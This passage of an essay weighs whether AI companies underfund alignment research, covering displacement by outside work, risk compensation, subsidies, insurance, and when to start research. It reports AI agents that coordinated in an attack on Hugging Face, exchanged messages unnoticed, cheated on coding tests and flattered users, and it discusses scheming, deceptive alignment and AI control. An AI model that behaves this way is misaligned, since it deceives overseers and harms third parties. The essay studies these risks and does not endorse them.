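Some of the pressure came from employees. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other people who had led safety work. If skilled staff will resign over safety, even an employer that cares only about profit has to take their ethical concerns into account. This pressure depends on staff knowing about a fault and having somewhere else to work.

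Governments also influenced what the companies did. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay Astra, and both companies were dealing with a voluntary federal review of new models. Anthropic had to answer questions from Congress about its incidents. Legal orders can also cause delays that look like caution. In June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company then disabled both for every customer, according to The Next Web. Anthropic lost sales because it was complying with an order, so the loss is not evidence of its willingness to pay for safety.

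Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also describes how one company's good practices can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

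The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also disputes the broader claim about sacrifice, because he thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Recruitment also rewards only what candidates can see, which includes companies' public commitments but not the training tasks that Anthropic found to be faulty in April.

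### One company acting alone

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The company had promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning, about a single developer pausing to add safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

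The new policy relies on published plans and risk reports instead. One of these, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Missing a goal may embarrass the company but doesn't oblige it to stop.

Anthropic continued to accept some delays for safety when it dropped the pledge. It discarded three days of training that same month and froze its training tasks in April. These measures delayed its work by only days or weeks. Anthropic was no longer willing to promise a pause with no fixed end while rivals continued, which the old pledge could have required.

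Seven months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was doing more and more of the work of building new AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
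2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. The second needs other companies to take part and possibly a change in the law, because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition rules. Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

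His argument implies that a company acting alone has too little incentive to slow down as much as he thinks necessary. He blames commercial incentives for a possible race to the bottom, and writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone would presumably lose some of that advantage. The two developers in the race face the same problem, since each would test its product if it could trust the other to do the same.

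The argument doesn't imply that a company acting alone has too little incentive to pay for alignment research. A developer can hire more researchers without delaying a release. Funding and release timing are connected only if the research needs time more than money, for example because researchers must study one generation of models before anyone trains the next. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a company might fund alignment research generously and still release models before the research is ready.

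Critics think he has other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone might preserve its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to the later essay, arguing that the largest developers would write the rules that applied to them and keep others out. But even if the critics are right about his motives, Anthropic wants its rivals to slow down too because it would lose by slowing down alone.

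The companies quickly agreed to the proposal, at least in words. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed it and promised to admit outside evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also supported it. However, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

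In November Anthropic slowed down alone. Amodei called its six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it, unless the company made up the time later. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. The delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's motives than either essay, because publishing an essay requires almost no sacrifice. It also shows that a company can act without an agreement, though Anthropic may not be typical, since its leaders have strong views on safety.

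Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much coordination might change Anthropic's behaviour, though the company calls its own rule an experiment and may lengthen the delay.

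## Whether outside research adds to company work or displaces it

Even a company that does too little research on steering does some. If outsiders take over that work, the company can spend its money on something else, and total research on steering may not increase. People who want to fund outside research therefore have to show both that companies do too little and that they won't cut their own research in response.

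### How a company might respond

The company in the 20√x example captures 30% of the benefit from its research, so it spends $9 million when the best amount is $100 million. Suppose a foundation pays for $5 million of research that is a *perfect substitute*, meaning the company can use it exactly as if it were its own. The company still wants only $9 million of research in total, because each dollar beyond that would bring it less than a dollar. It therefore cuts its own spending to $4 million, and the foundation has in effect given it $5 million.

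If the foundation pays for $16 million of research, the company stops paying for its own, so the total is $16 million. The benefit to society rises from $60 million to $80 million. The foundation's first $9 million only replaces the company's money, so the whole improvement comes from the other $7 million.

Displacement is the smallest problem where companies have the weakest incentives, because outside research can't displace more work than the company would have done. In the version of the example with two kinds of failure, the company spends $25 million on visible failures and $250,000 on hidden ones. An outside programme of $10 million on visible failures would add nothing to the total, because the company would cut its own spending by the same amount. The same programme on hidden failures would add $9.75 million, because the company would have only $250,000 to cut.

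Outside research can also lead a company to spend more on its own research. Suppose an outsider discovers a cheap way to measure whether agents follow instructions. Every later experiment becomes more informative, and the benefit of research rises from 20√x to 30√x. The company now receives 9√x, and an extra dollar brings it 4.5/√x, so it increases its budget from $9 million to $20.25 million. The benefit to society rises from $60 million to $135 million. The best budget for society also rises, from $100 million to $225 million, so the company still spends only 9% of it.

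### The argument that safety work cancels itself out

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 EA Forum post, applies similar reasoning to AI companies and describes two processes that tend to undo the effect of extra safety work.

The first is commercial. Safety research protects a company's brand and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation, so a company keeps paying for it until another dollar would earn as much spent on making its models more capable. An outsider who produces something the company would have paid for anyway, such as a way to train models not to take harmful actions, adds roughly nothing.

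Outside research may even do slight harm, because a company can spend what it saves on building more powerful AI faster. Published work can free money at every company that uses it. If four developers are each about to spend $9 million on the same research in secret, $5 million of equivalent published research lets each of them spend $5 million less. Because they were duplicating each other's work, they lose no knowledge, but together they have $20 million more for other things. The post treats this effect as minor because, in its view, companies' safety budgets are small.

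The post also makes several exceptions. People who care about safety may do a job better than their company requires, and may stop the company from hiding a problem in a way that produces deceptive models. Some companies may spend more on preventing catastrophes than profit would justify. Research aimed specifically at existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, is less useful commercially, so companies are less likely to do it. The post advises funders to be wary of work that "could maybe also come out of an AI lab in a couple months". It doesn't claim that funders have wasted much money this way so far, because companies had little incentive to do relevant work until recently. According to the post, the Hugging Face incident changed that.

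The second process works like a thermostat. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. As warning signs then become less common, awareness and effort fall. On this view, outside work that prevents incidents also leads others to do less to prevent them.

How much outside work adds to total safety effort depends on how strongly companies respond to incidents. Suppose there would be 100 incidents a year without any safety work, and each unit of effort prevents one. If a company provides four units for every incident that still occurs, it settles at 80 units and 20 incidents. When outsiders add 10 units, the company cuts its own effort to 72 units and 18 incidents remain, so total effort rises by only two units. If the company provides only one unit per remaining incident, the same outside work raises the total by five. In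 general, when the company provides k units per remaining incident, each outside unit raises total effort by 1/(1 + k) units.

Nobody has measured k, and the post accepts that the adjustment is slow and uneven. More than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed agents exchanging messages, but the tests still resumed. Outside work can prevent harm during such delays, even if companies would eventually have done the same work themselves.

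According to the post, safety effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the visible warning signs, but actual safety could be much worse, for example if AI systems are scheming to appear well behaved. Hidden failures produce no warning signs, so companies have no reason to respond to them, and outsiders who fix them displace very little company work. If outsiders expose these failures, they create a new warning sign, which should lead companies to do more.

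The post also concludes from this model that if only a large incident would lead governments to agree a treaty, research that prevents such incidents could do harm. It therefore suggests that companies wait to use AI control, the methods that limit what a misaligned model can do, until AI systems would be able to take over the world if those methods weren't in place.

That advice depends on recognising the right moment, and the post says that people may be very uncertain about whether AI systems could take over. It also acknowledges uncertainty about how long companies need to put control measures in place. Any incident that they allow in the meantime may harm others who had no part in the decision, as happened to Hugging Face. A footnote weakens the case further by noting that small incidents might lead to safety work that prevents the large one anyway.

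The post favours three alternatives to research that resembles company work: ambitious alignment methods that may be useful only later, ways of verifying a treaty, and political advocacy. *Best practices already exist* (2026) also argues that finding more best practices isn't the main bottleneck, and reports that 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the middle of that year. Advocacy has a displacement problem too, because technology companies can lobby more in response. The equilibrium post argues that advocates would still gain overall, partly because the public distrusts those companies.

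### Safer methods and riskier products

Outside research can increase the total amount of safety work and still leave the world no safer. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes displacement from *risk compensation*, in which a company uses the extra safety to justify taking more risks. The standard example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The post suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect by making some developers comfortable releasing more capable models.

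Its model has one AI company that does no safety work of its own, so displacement is impossible. Outsiders provide an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses how far to push its models' capabilities, C. The company chooses C to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

The first part is how much the company values the outcome if there is no catastrophe. On this scale, catastrophe counts as zero and life without advanced AI is worth k. The second part is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which falls as C rises, but more slowly if S is large. The company does best with C = S − k, or with C = 0 if S is smaller than k.

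If k is zero, the company raises capabilities (C) in step with safety work (S), and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at about 37% however much safety work outsiders do. If k is 1, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely. When S is 1, the company builds nothing and everyone is safe. When S is 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 61%. When S is 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47%. The company is better off by its own standards each time S rises, because it values the extra capabilities more than the safety it gives up.

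These results are so extreme because the model sets no limit on how valuable greater capabilities can be. The post gives aviation as a more normal case. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. The post leaves open whether risk compensation is large or small for AI.

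Risk compensation depends on what the company believes about its models. A better steering method may lead it to give agents wider permissions, while a test that reveals a hidden fault should make it more cautious. One commenter on the post recommends telling people when a safety measure has achieved less than they think. Outsiders are well placed to do this because they aren't selling the product.

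### Whether companies really cut back

There is little direct evidence of displacement in alignment research. Innovation Growth Lab estimated high returns for public research in general, which would be hard to explain if government money mostly replaced what companies would have spent. However, governments pay for a lot of basic science that no company would have done, so the estimate is weaker evidence about research that is close to a product.

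The equilibrium post also assumes that companies adjust their safety budgets according to what the work earns them. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team doesn't fit this assumption well. If Kahn's sources are right, the team's computing power depended heavily on whether Ilya Sutskever was there to ask for it. A company that sets budgets through internal politics may not notice that outsiders have made some of its research unnecessary, and may not increase its research when that would be profitable.

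Profitable work can also go undone for years. People were paying for things online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it easy for programmers to add payments to a website, didn't exist until 2010. If an outsider does something several years before a company would have, people benefit from it for those extra years, even if the company's version would have been just as good.

It is often unclear what companies would have done without outside research. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, another EA Forum post, thinks that developers would probably have worked on interpretability without any AI safety movement, because customers don't want a black box. If so, outside funding for interpretability has mostly displaced company money. But Delaney and colleagues weren't sure that commercial incentives explained Anthropic's many papers on the subject.

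Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives two reasons to doubt that customers made this research popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of related grant-makers. Google DeepMind had also just announced that it was pulling back from some of its work in the area, which would be surprising if customers were insisting on it. But a company might abandon one method because it hoped another would satisfy the same customers.

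METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems is the clearest recent case of outsiders prompting company work. The review may have replaced some of OpenAI's own search for faults, but it also found faults that OpenAI's engineers hadn't known about and could then repair.

### What outsiders can do that companies can't

Companies can't easily replace independent testing, because a developer's own tests, however thorough, aren't independent. A hospital choosing between two agents has good reason to prefer an outsider's verdict to either seller's. Independent testing can also strengthen a company's own incentives. If buyers could tell which agents are reliable, a developer might capture 40% of the benefit of its research instead of 30%. In the 20√x example, it would then spend $16 million on research instead of $9 million, so a test that cost outsiders $1 million would add $7 million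 of company research.

Outsiders can also publish what a company would prefer to keep quiet. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. By his account, some research never happens, and counts of published papers can't measure that loss. He spoke anonymously and described only one company.

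Outside research may also add to company work when it is basic research. A general result about how to supervise systems more capable than people would help every developer, so its discoverer would capture very little of the benefit. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that the company used to leave room for research without a commercial application. He suspects researchers there now find it harder to stay insulated from commercial pressure.

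Outside researchers may neglect the same problems that companies do, as universities did with sycophancy and reward hacking. Non-profits rely on a small group of donors. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". It is also Transformer's main funder.

Many non-profit researchers came from the companies they now study, and they often share friends or offices with people who still work there. Transformer's reporter found that people mostly handle these conflicts of interest in good faith, but worries that the same few ideas will dominate everyone's priorities. Outsiders who think like the companies' own safety teams are more likely to repeat the companies' research and miss the same faults.

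### What outsiders lack

Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to Transformer. No university computer science department can pay for that. Outsiders usually can't examine the internals of the best commercial models either, and they don't have the companies' records of how people use their products. A PhD student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

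Many useful projects don't require training a leading model. Researchers at Stanford invented DPO without doing so, and El and Zou needed only two small models to study which behaviors competition rewards. Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy by sending ordinary requests to commercial chatbots. But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and some methods, such as debate, don't work well on small models.

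Access isn't equal inside companies either. Some employees told Transformer that they have little more access than academics do. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thinks many researchers still feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. If a researcher leaves a non-profit for a developer, the company's safety team grows but the total number of safety researchers stays the same. Programmes that train new people are more likely to increase that total. Applications to one of them, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years, so there seem to be many more willing people than places.

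Independent testing needs the most access and depends most on companies' goodwill. OpenAI, for example, chose which dates the investigation of the Hugging Face incident could cover. A company could also admit friendly evaluators and keep out critical ones. A law that guaranteed access might solve this problem, but extra funding would not.

AI systems that do alignment research could worsen the shortage of computing. A university with few chips can still compete by having good ideas, but if agents did most of the work, what an organisation could achieve would depend on how many agents it could run and how good they were. Developers have their newest models before anyone else. Anthropic's waiting period for using new models in AI research exempts safety work, so its safety staff can use them immediately.

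Automation would also change the companies' incentives. A developer will decline a project that costs $10 million and brings in $5 million, but will accept it if agents reduce the cost to $4 million. Companies might then do much of the research that outsiders do now. Someone would still have to check the agents' findings, particularly if the agents had learned to cheat on coding tests. Outsiders might add more by checking those findings than by running fewer, older agents themselves.

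### Research that companies will want

The forum post that defined alignment windfalls recommends looking for alignment methods that companies will soon profit from, which is almost the opposite of what the equilibrium post recommends. Companies can choose only among methods they know about, and the post gives two reasons why they know too few. Start-ups tend to pursue whatever looks most promising for the next month or two, and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. Academics have more freedom to explore unproven ideas, and they normally publish the results.

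The post's main example is *factored cognition*, which means dividing a hard question into smaller tasks that people can check separately. Elicit, an AI research assistant, does this with tasks such as reviewing scientific literature. Its users risk their reputations on the answers, so they value seeing where each one came from. The post's author works on Elicit, so has an interest in this example.

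The equilibrium post's reasoning implies that a windfall is worth only the time it saves, because some company would have found it eventually. An outsider who finds one three months early has accomplished little, but one who finds it five years early may have done more good than someone who spent the same money on a method that no company would ever use. Another great advantage of windfalls is that nobody has to persuade companies to adopt them, as was the case with DPO.

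A method that raises profits within a year usually improves something customers can see. It may also make AI more profitable in general and speed up its development, as critics said RLHF did. Funders who support only such methods would exclude most work on hidden failures and anything that takes longer than a year to raise profits.

### Who should pay for the spillovers

The usual economic argument for public research grants is that companies do too little research because they ignore its benefits to others (spillovers), which a government can take into account. But a grant for outside research isn't always the cheapest way to correct this. If outside research is a perfect substitute for a company's own, the company stops doing its own, and a government that wants $100 million of research has to pay for all of it.

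The government could instead pay 70 cents of every dollar spent on the company's alignment research. The company would then pay 30 cents per dollar of research, so it would fund more until an extra dollar of research brought it only 30 cents. That happens when total spending reaches $100 million, of which the government would pay $70 million and the company $30 million. In general, the right subsidy rate is the share of the benefit that the company doesn't capture.

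A subsidy for alignment research works only if officials can tell that research from other work. A company that receives 70 cents for every dollar it spends on alignment research will try to label as much of its product work as possible as alignment. The subsidy is also poorly suited to research on hidden failures. A company that captures 5% of the benefit of that research would need a subsidy of 95%, and the company would still choose the projects and decide what to publish. The government would probably do better to pay outsiders for that kind of research.

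Insurers might pay for some of the research instead. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers provide too little safety research because its costs are fixed and upfront, while many of its benefits go to others. A serious accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and no company has enough reason to prevent such accidents by itself. He proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to insure the few largest developers against catastrophes. Insurers in other industries have sometimes paid for safety research and enforced safety rules.

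Such an insurer would have a reason to count benefits that each developer ignores. Suppose 30% of the benefit of one developer's research goes to that developer, 30% to its rivals and 40% to the public. A mutual that acted for all the developers would count 60% and spend $36 million, four times as much as one developer alone. The developers would pay for the research through their premiums, so it wouldn't be outside research, but it could make some outside research unnecessary.

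Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doesn't expect the market to create this insurer unless the government makes developers buy the cover. He acknowledges that insurers in some industries have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information. An insurer saves money only by preventing claims. If nobody can trace a harm to an AI system, nobody will make a claim, and the insurer has no more reason than the developer to pay for research on that harm.

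## Whether a shortfall justifies starting early

If companies do too little research on steering, outsiders have a reason to do some, but not necessarily to do it now. A funder could save its money until AI systems are more capable, when it should be clearer what companies have left undone. When Christiano posed the steering problem in 2014, he gave six reasons not to wait. Several apply even if companies will eventually pay for a solution.

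### Christiano's six reasons

The full version on Arbital gives them in this order:

1. The problem may be hard. Christiano thought it was probably much easier than building AI, but if it turned out to be difficult, he wanted people to find out early.
2. It may help people understand AI, because the difficulty of saying exactly what you want is a basic challenge.
3. It should grow alongside AI. Researchers study the theory of prediction before it has commercial value, and they could treat steering the same way.
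4. "Nine women can't make a baby in one month." Adding people to a large field speeds it up less and less, so a few people working for longer may achieve more.
5. AI progress may be surprising, and important abilities could arrive early or suddenly.
6. The field is sparse. So few people had worked on steering that each newcomer was likely to make rapid progress.

Of the arguments for starting early, the one that depends most on developers having weak incentives is that few people work on steering. If developers had already hired thousands of people to work on it, a newcomer would find fewer easy discoveries left. The argument that early work might help us understand AI better depends partly on weak incentives too, since companies have little reason to pay for basic research.

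The other four reasons hold even if companies will eventually fund the research. A hard problem takes a long time to solve whoever funds it, and funding in the final year can't make up for the years lost before it. If AI advances faster than expected, a company that intended to start in time may still start late. These arguments assume that companies don't yet fund enough of this research, but that could simply be because the products that need it don't exist yet.

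Some of Christiano's estimates have aged less well than his warning against confidence in them. He thought people probably wouldn't reproduce human abilities "in the next few decades", and that they would probably have ample notice. He warned against confidence because 15 years was only 20% of the history of modern computing. Twelve years later, his few decades aren't over, but developers already sell agents that do hours of skilled programming unsupervised, and Amodei has called for a slowdown partly because AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI.

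Christiano also guessed that there was 1,000 to 10,000 times as much basic research on AI as research directly relevant to steering. The closest recent figures come from Strauss and colleagues, who classed about one in eight generative AI papers from 11 leading institutions as safety or reliability research. Even if only a tenth of those were about steering, the ratio would be about 80 to 1. The ratio is probably higher across the whole field, because these institutions do an unusual amount of safety work, but steering research is clearly less sparse than it was. The argument from sparseness is now stronger for particular topics than for steering research as a whole. The same data contained only 22 papers on sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking.

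### More people or more years

A few people who start early can make more progress than many who start late, because people in a crowded field duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. As an invented example, suppose a year's progress equals the square root of the number of researchers. Ten people then make about 3.16 units of progress a year, or 31.6 in ten years. A hundred people working for one year make only 10 units, although both projects use 100 person-years of labour.

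In this example, a rich company could still catch up after a late start by employing a thousand people, who would make 31.6 units in a single year. That would take ten times as much labour, but a developer with enough to gain might pay for it.

Late researchers also have the advantage of studying the real systems. If this makes their year p times as productive, a hundred of them achieve 10p units, and waiting wins when p is more than about 3.2. The threshold depends on how badly crowding slows research. If N researchers make N^a units of progress a year, waiting wins when late work is more than

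10^(1 − a)

times as productive. If a is 0.8, crowding does little harm and the threshold is only about 1.6. If a is 0.2, the threshold is about 6.3. Nobody has measured a for alignment research.

A funder can combine the two plans. When late work is 3.16 times as productive, each plan alone achieves 31.6 units, but employing five people for ten years and then fifty people for one late year achieves about 44.7. Crowding affects each year separately, so leaving the early years empty is wasteful. The advantage of combining the plans shrinks as late work becomes more productive. If late work is ten times as productive, the best plan employs slightly less than one person at a time in the early years and achieves only 5% more than waiting.

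Companies' future spending can strengthen the case for outsiders to start early. Suppose four people work on a problem now, and developers will assign 400 to it once the problem affects their sales. A fifth person would add about 0.24 units of progress this year. If she waited and became the 401st, she would add about 0.025 units, before accounting for any advantage late researchers have. She should wait only if that advantage would make her work more than nine times as productive.

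This assumes that early progress adds to later progress. If the 400 company researchers could rediscover within a month everything the early group had learned, the early group would have saved them only that month.

### The case for waiting

Christiano acknowledged in 2014 that the work would be easier later, and that people who waited could skip it if the problem turned out to be unimportant. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that the great majority of effective safety work will happen when people have systems much closer to posing a risk. Researchers could then study realistic examples of reward hacking, or of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to protect other aims.

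He also thought much of the older work on alignment was necessary only if learning from human feedback took an impractical amount of feedback. His own experiments had shown that it didn't, at least for simple tasks, so people who had spent years avoiding the need for feedback had worked on a problem that mostly disappeared.

Christiano's 2014 document shows how hard it is to choose a method in advance. In reviewing existing research, he considered *preference learning*, which infers what people want from their decisions, less directly applicable than inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. Three years later he helped develop RLHF, which learns from people's decisions and became a commercial standard. A funder who followed his ranking would have neglected the method that companies adopted first, though he may still be right about the full steering problem,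 which RLHF hasn't solved.

He had anticipated part of this objection. He expected many early solutions to be useless for the abilities that people actually developed, and all of them to be incomplete. He hoped ideas that helped with many versions of the problem would remain useful, and that researchers could adjust their assumptions as AI progressed.

Nate Soares, of MIRI, argues against waiting because some research has to happen in sequence. In his simplified model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year projects and do them all at once. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it is 24 years away, the effort fails, even if researchers have finished the other 900 person-years.

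Soares thinks many people could share the work of studying how a finished model behaves, but not the work of finding the right concepts for a theory of minds, which he compares to Einstein's development of general relativity. He thinks fields sometimes advance only when a new generation learns the old theory well enough to replace it.

Soares also considers the objection that talented people and commercial money will turn to alignment once dangerous AI is close. He doubts the world will respond so sensibly. Even if it does, he argues, a field that has to rethink its foundations three times is unlikely to do so in five years.

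If Soares is right, even an enormous commercial incentive could come too late. However, his figure of 25 years is an illustration, and it isn't clear that the steering problem needs a theory of this kind. Christiano's approach is to implement basic solutions, see where they fail and fix the failures. That also has to happen in sequence, but each step requires a system that works well enough for its failures to be informative, so starting earlier helps only until researchers have learned what they can from existing models.

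### What to do first

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that the best time to work depends on the kind of work. He calls the main reason for delay *nearsightedness*, because people see distant problems less clearly. Someone might spend a decade on AI safety and then learn that another danger was more urgent, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. A funder who waits can see what companies do before deciding what to add. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

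Ord thought other kinds of work were more valuable early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner saves more effort. Education and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first, and an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also included research that has to happen in stages, but he was least certain about this. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25 years.

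In 2014, Ord recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on recruitment, training and choosing a direction, and leave more of the specific research until afterwards. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, while leading researchers gave a median of 2050. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his schedule, specific research should now get a larger share of the effort.

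Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, qualifies Ord's advice. Nobody knows when human-level AI will come. If it comes soon, only the people already working can prepare for it, rather than the many who would have time to if it came late. An extra researcher may therefore add more in the early scenario, even if that scenario is less likely.

Cotton-Barratt compares AI that arrives within 20 years, which he calls S for "soon", with AI that arrives in the following 50 years, which he calls L for "later". He assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work people do on it. An extra researcher then adds ten times as much to a total of 100 as to a total of 1,000. The relative value of extra work aimed at the two scenarios is

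v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early AI was less than a quarter as likely, but extra work on it was about three times as valuable.

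In his second model, extra work on the later scenario is instead about 1.5 times as valuable. This model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% higher from then on. The comparison therefore depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. Neither model's result is precise. In the first, multiplying the lowest estimates together gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that neither scenario is obviously more important by several orders of magnitude, and that people were perhaps neglecting the early one.

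His early scenario lasts until 2035, so about nine years of it remain. Developers' own work has probably also reduced the ratio of 10, because people have done much more alignment research since 2015 than a tiny academic field could have managed. Extra outside work is therefore less valuable, except on the problems companies avoid.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

It is hard to tell whether companies neglect long-term research, because nobody records the projects they never started. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gets around this problem by studying cancer drugs. American regulators usually want evidence that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer. A trial can produce that evidence quickly if most patients die within two years, but it takes much longer if most live for another ten. One privately sponsored trial for advanced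 prostate cancer took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute paid for another, for prostate cancer that hadn't spread, which took 18 years.

Survival rates are therefore a rough guide to how long a drug will take to reach the market. Budish and his co-authors compared these rates with the number of trials from 1973 to 2011, for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that hadn't spread, which had a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. On average, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

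Companies might have chosen the deadlier cancers for other reasons, such as stronger demand or better scientific opportunities. To check this, the researchers looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators often accept a *surrogate endpoint*. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes this as a biological measurement, such as a white blood cell count, that predicts survival years before anyone can observe it. Trials for the less deadly blood cancers therefore don't have to be longer than trials for the deadlier ones, and the number of trials didn't fall as survival rates rose. This suggests that the long wait was what discouraged research on other cancers.

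Patients also benefit from getting drugs sooner, so a delay isn't necessarily a market failure. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and privately funded trials fell by roughly another 4.4%. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor received public money. All six drugs or vaccines that regulators had approved to prevent cancer depended on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

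The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits. They valued those years at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The figure is too high as a measure of companies' neglect, because even an ideal funder would do more research if it could get results faster. Williams told The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, that the finding doesn't mean companies are doing anything wrong, given their incentives.

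Patents partly explain those incentives. An American patent usually lasts 20 years, and drug companies file for one before trials begin. A company whose trial takes 3 years can sell the drug for 17 years without competition, but after an 18-year trial it has only 2 years. Companies may also be too impatient. If a company discounts future benefits by 10% a year and society discounts them by 5%, the company gives a benefit 2 years away 91% of the weight that society does. For a benefit 10 years away, the figure falls to 63%. The study couldn't determine whether patents or impatience mattered more.

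Impatience would affect AI research in the same way, but patents probably matter less because a developer is more likely to protect an alignment method by keeping it secret. Secrecy still creates a similar problem if the method won't be useful for five years, since by then rivals may have discovered it themselves or hired people who know it. The cancer study is therefore reasonable evidence that companies underfund research with distant benefits, but its percentages don't apply to AI.

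If outside researchers found a quick test that reliably predicted how future models would behave on work nobody can check, a developer could see results within months and would have more reason to pay for research. Cotra's sandwiching experiments are an attempt at this. Such a test would serve as a surrogate endpoint, but doctors can compare blood counts with how long patients actually live, while nobody can yet compare a steering test with the behaviour of models that don't exist. Developers who trained models to pass a poor test would also be encouraging reward hacking.

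### What "early" can mean in late 2026

One of the best reasons for waiting in 2014 was that researchers had no capable systems to experiment on. By late 2026 they have models that cheat on tests, flatter users and break into other companies' servers, so a lack of realistic examples of reward hacking is no longer a reason to wait. Researchers still can't study systems whose work is beyond every available expert, except through substitutes such as sandwiching.

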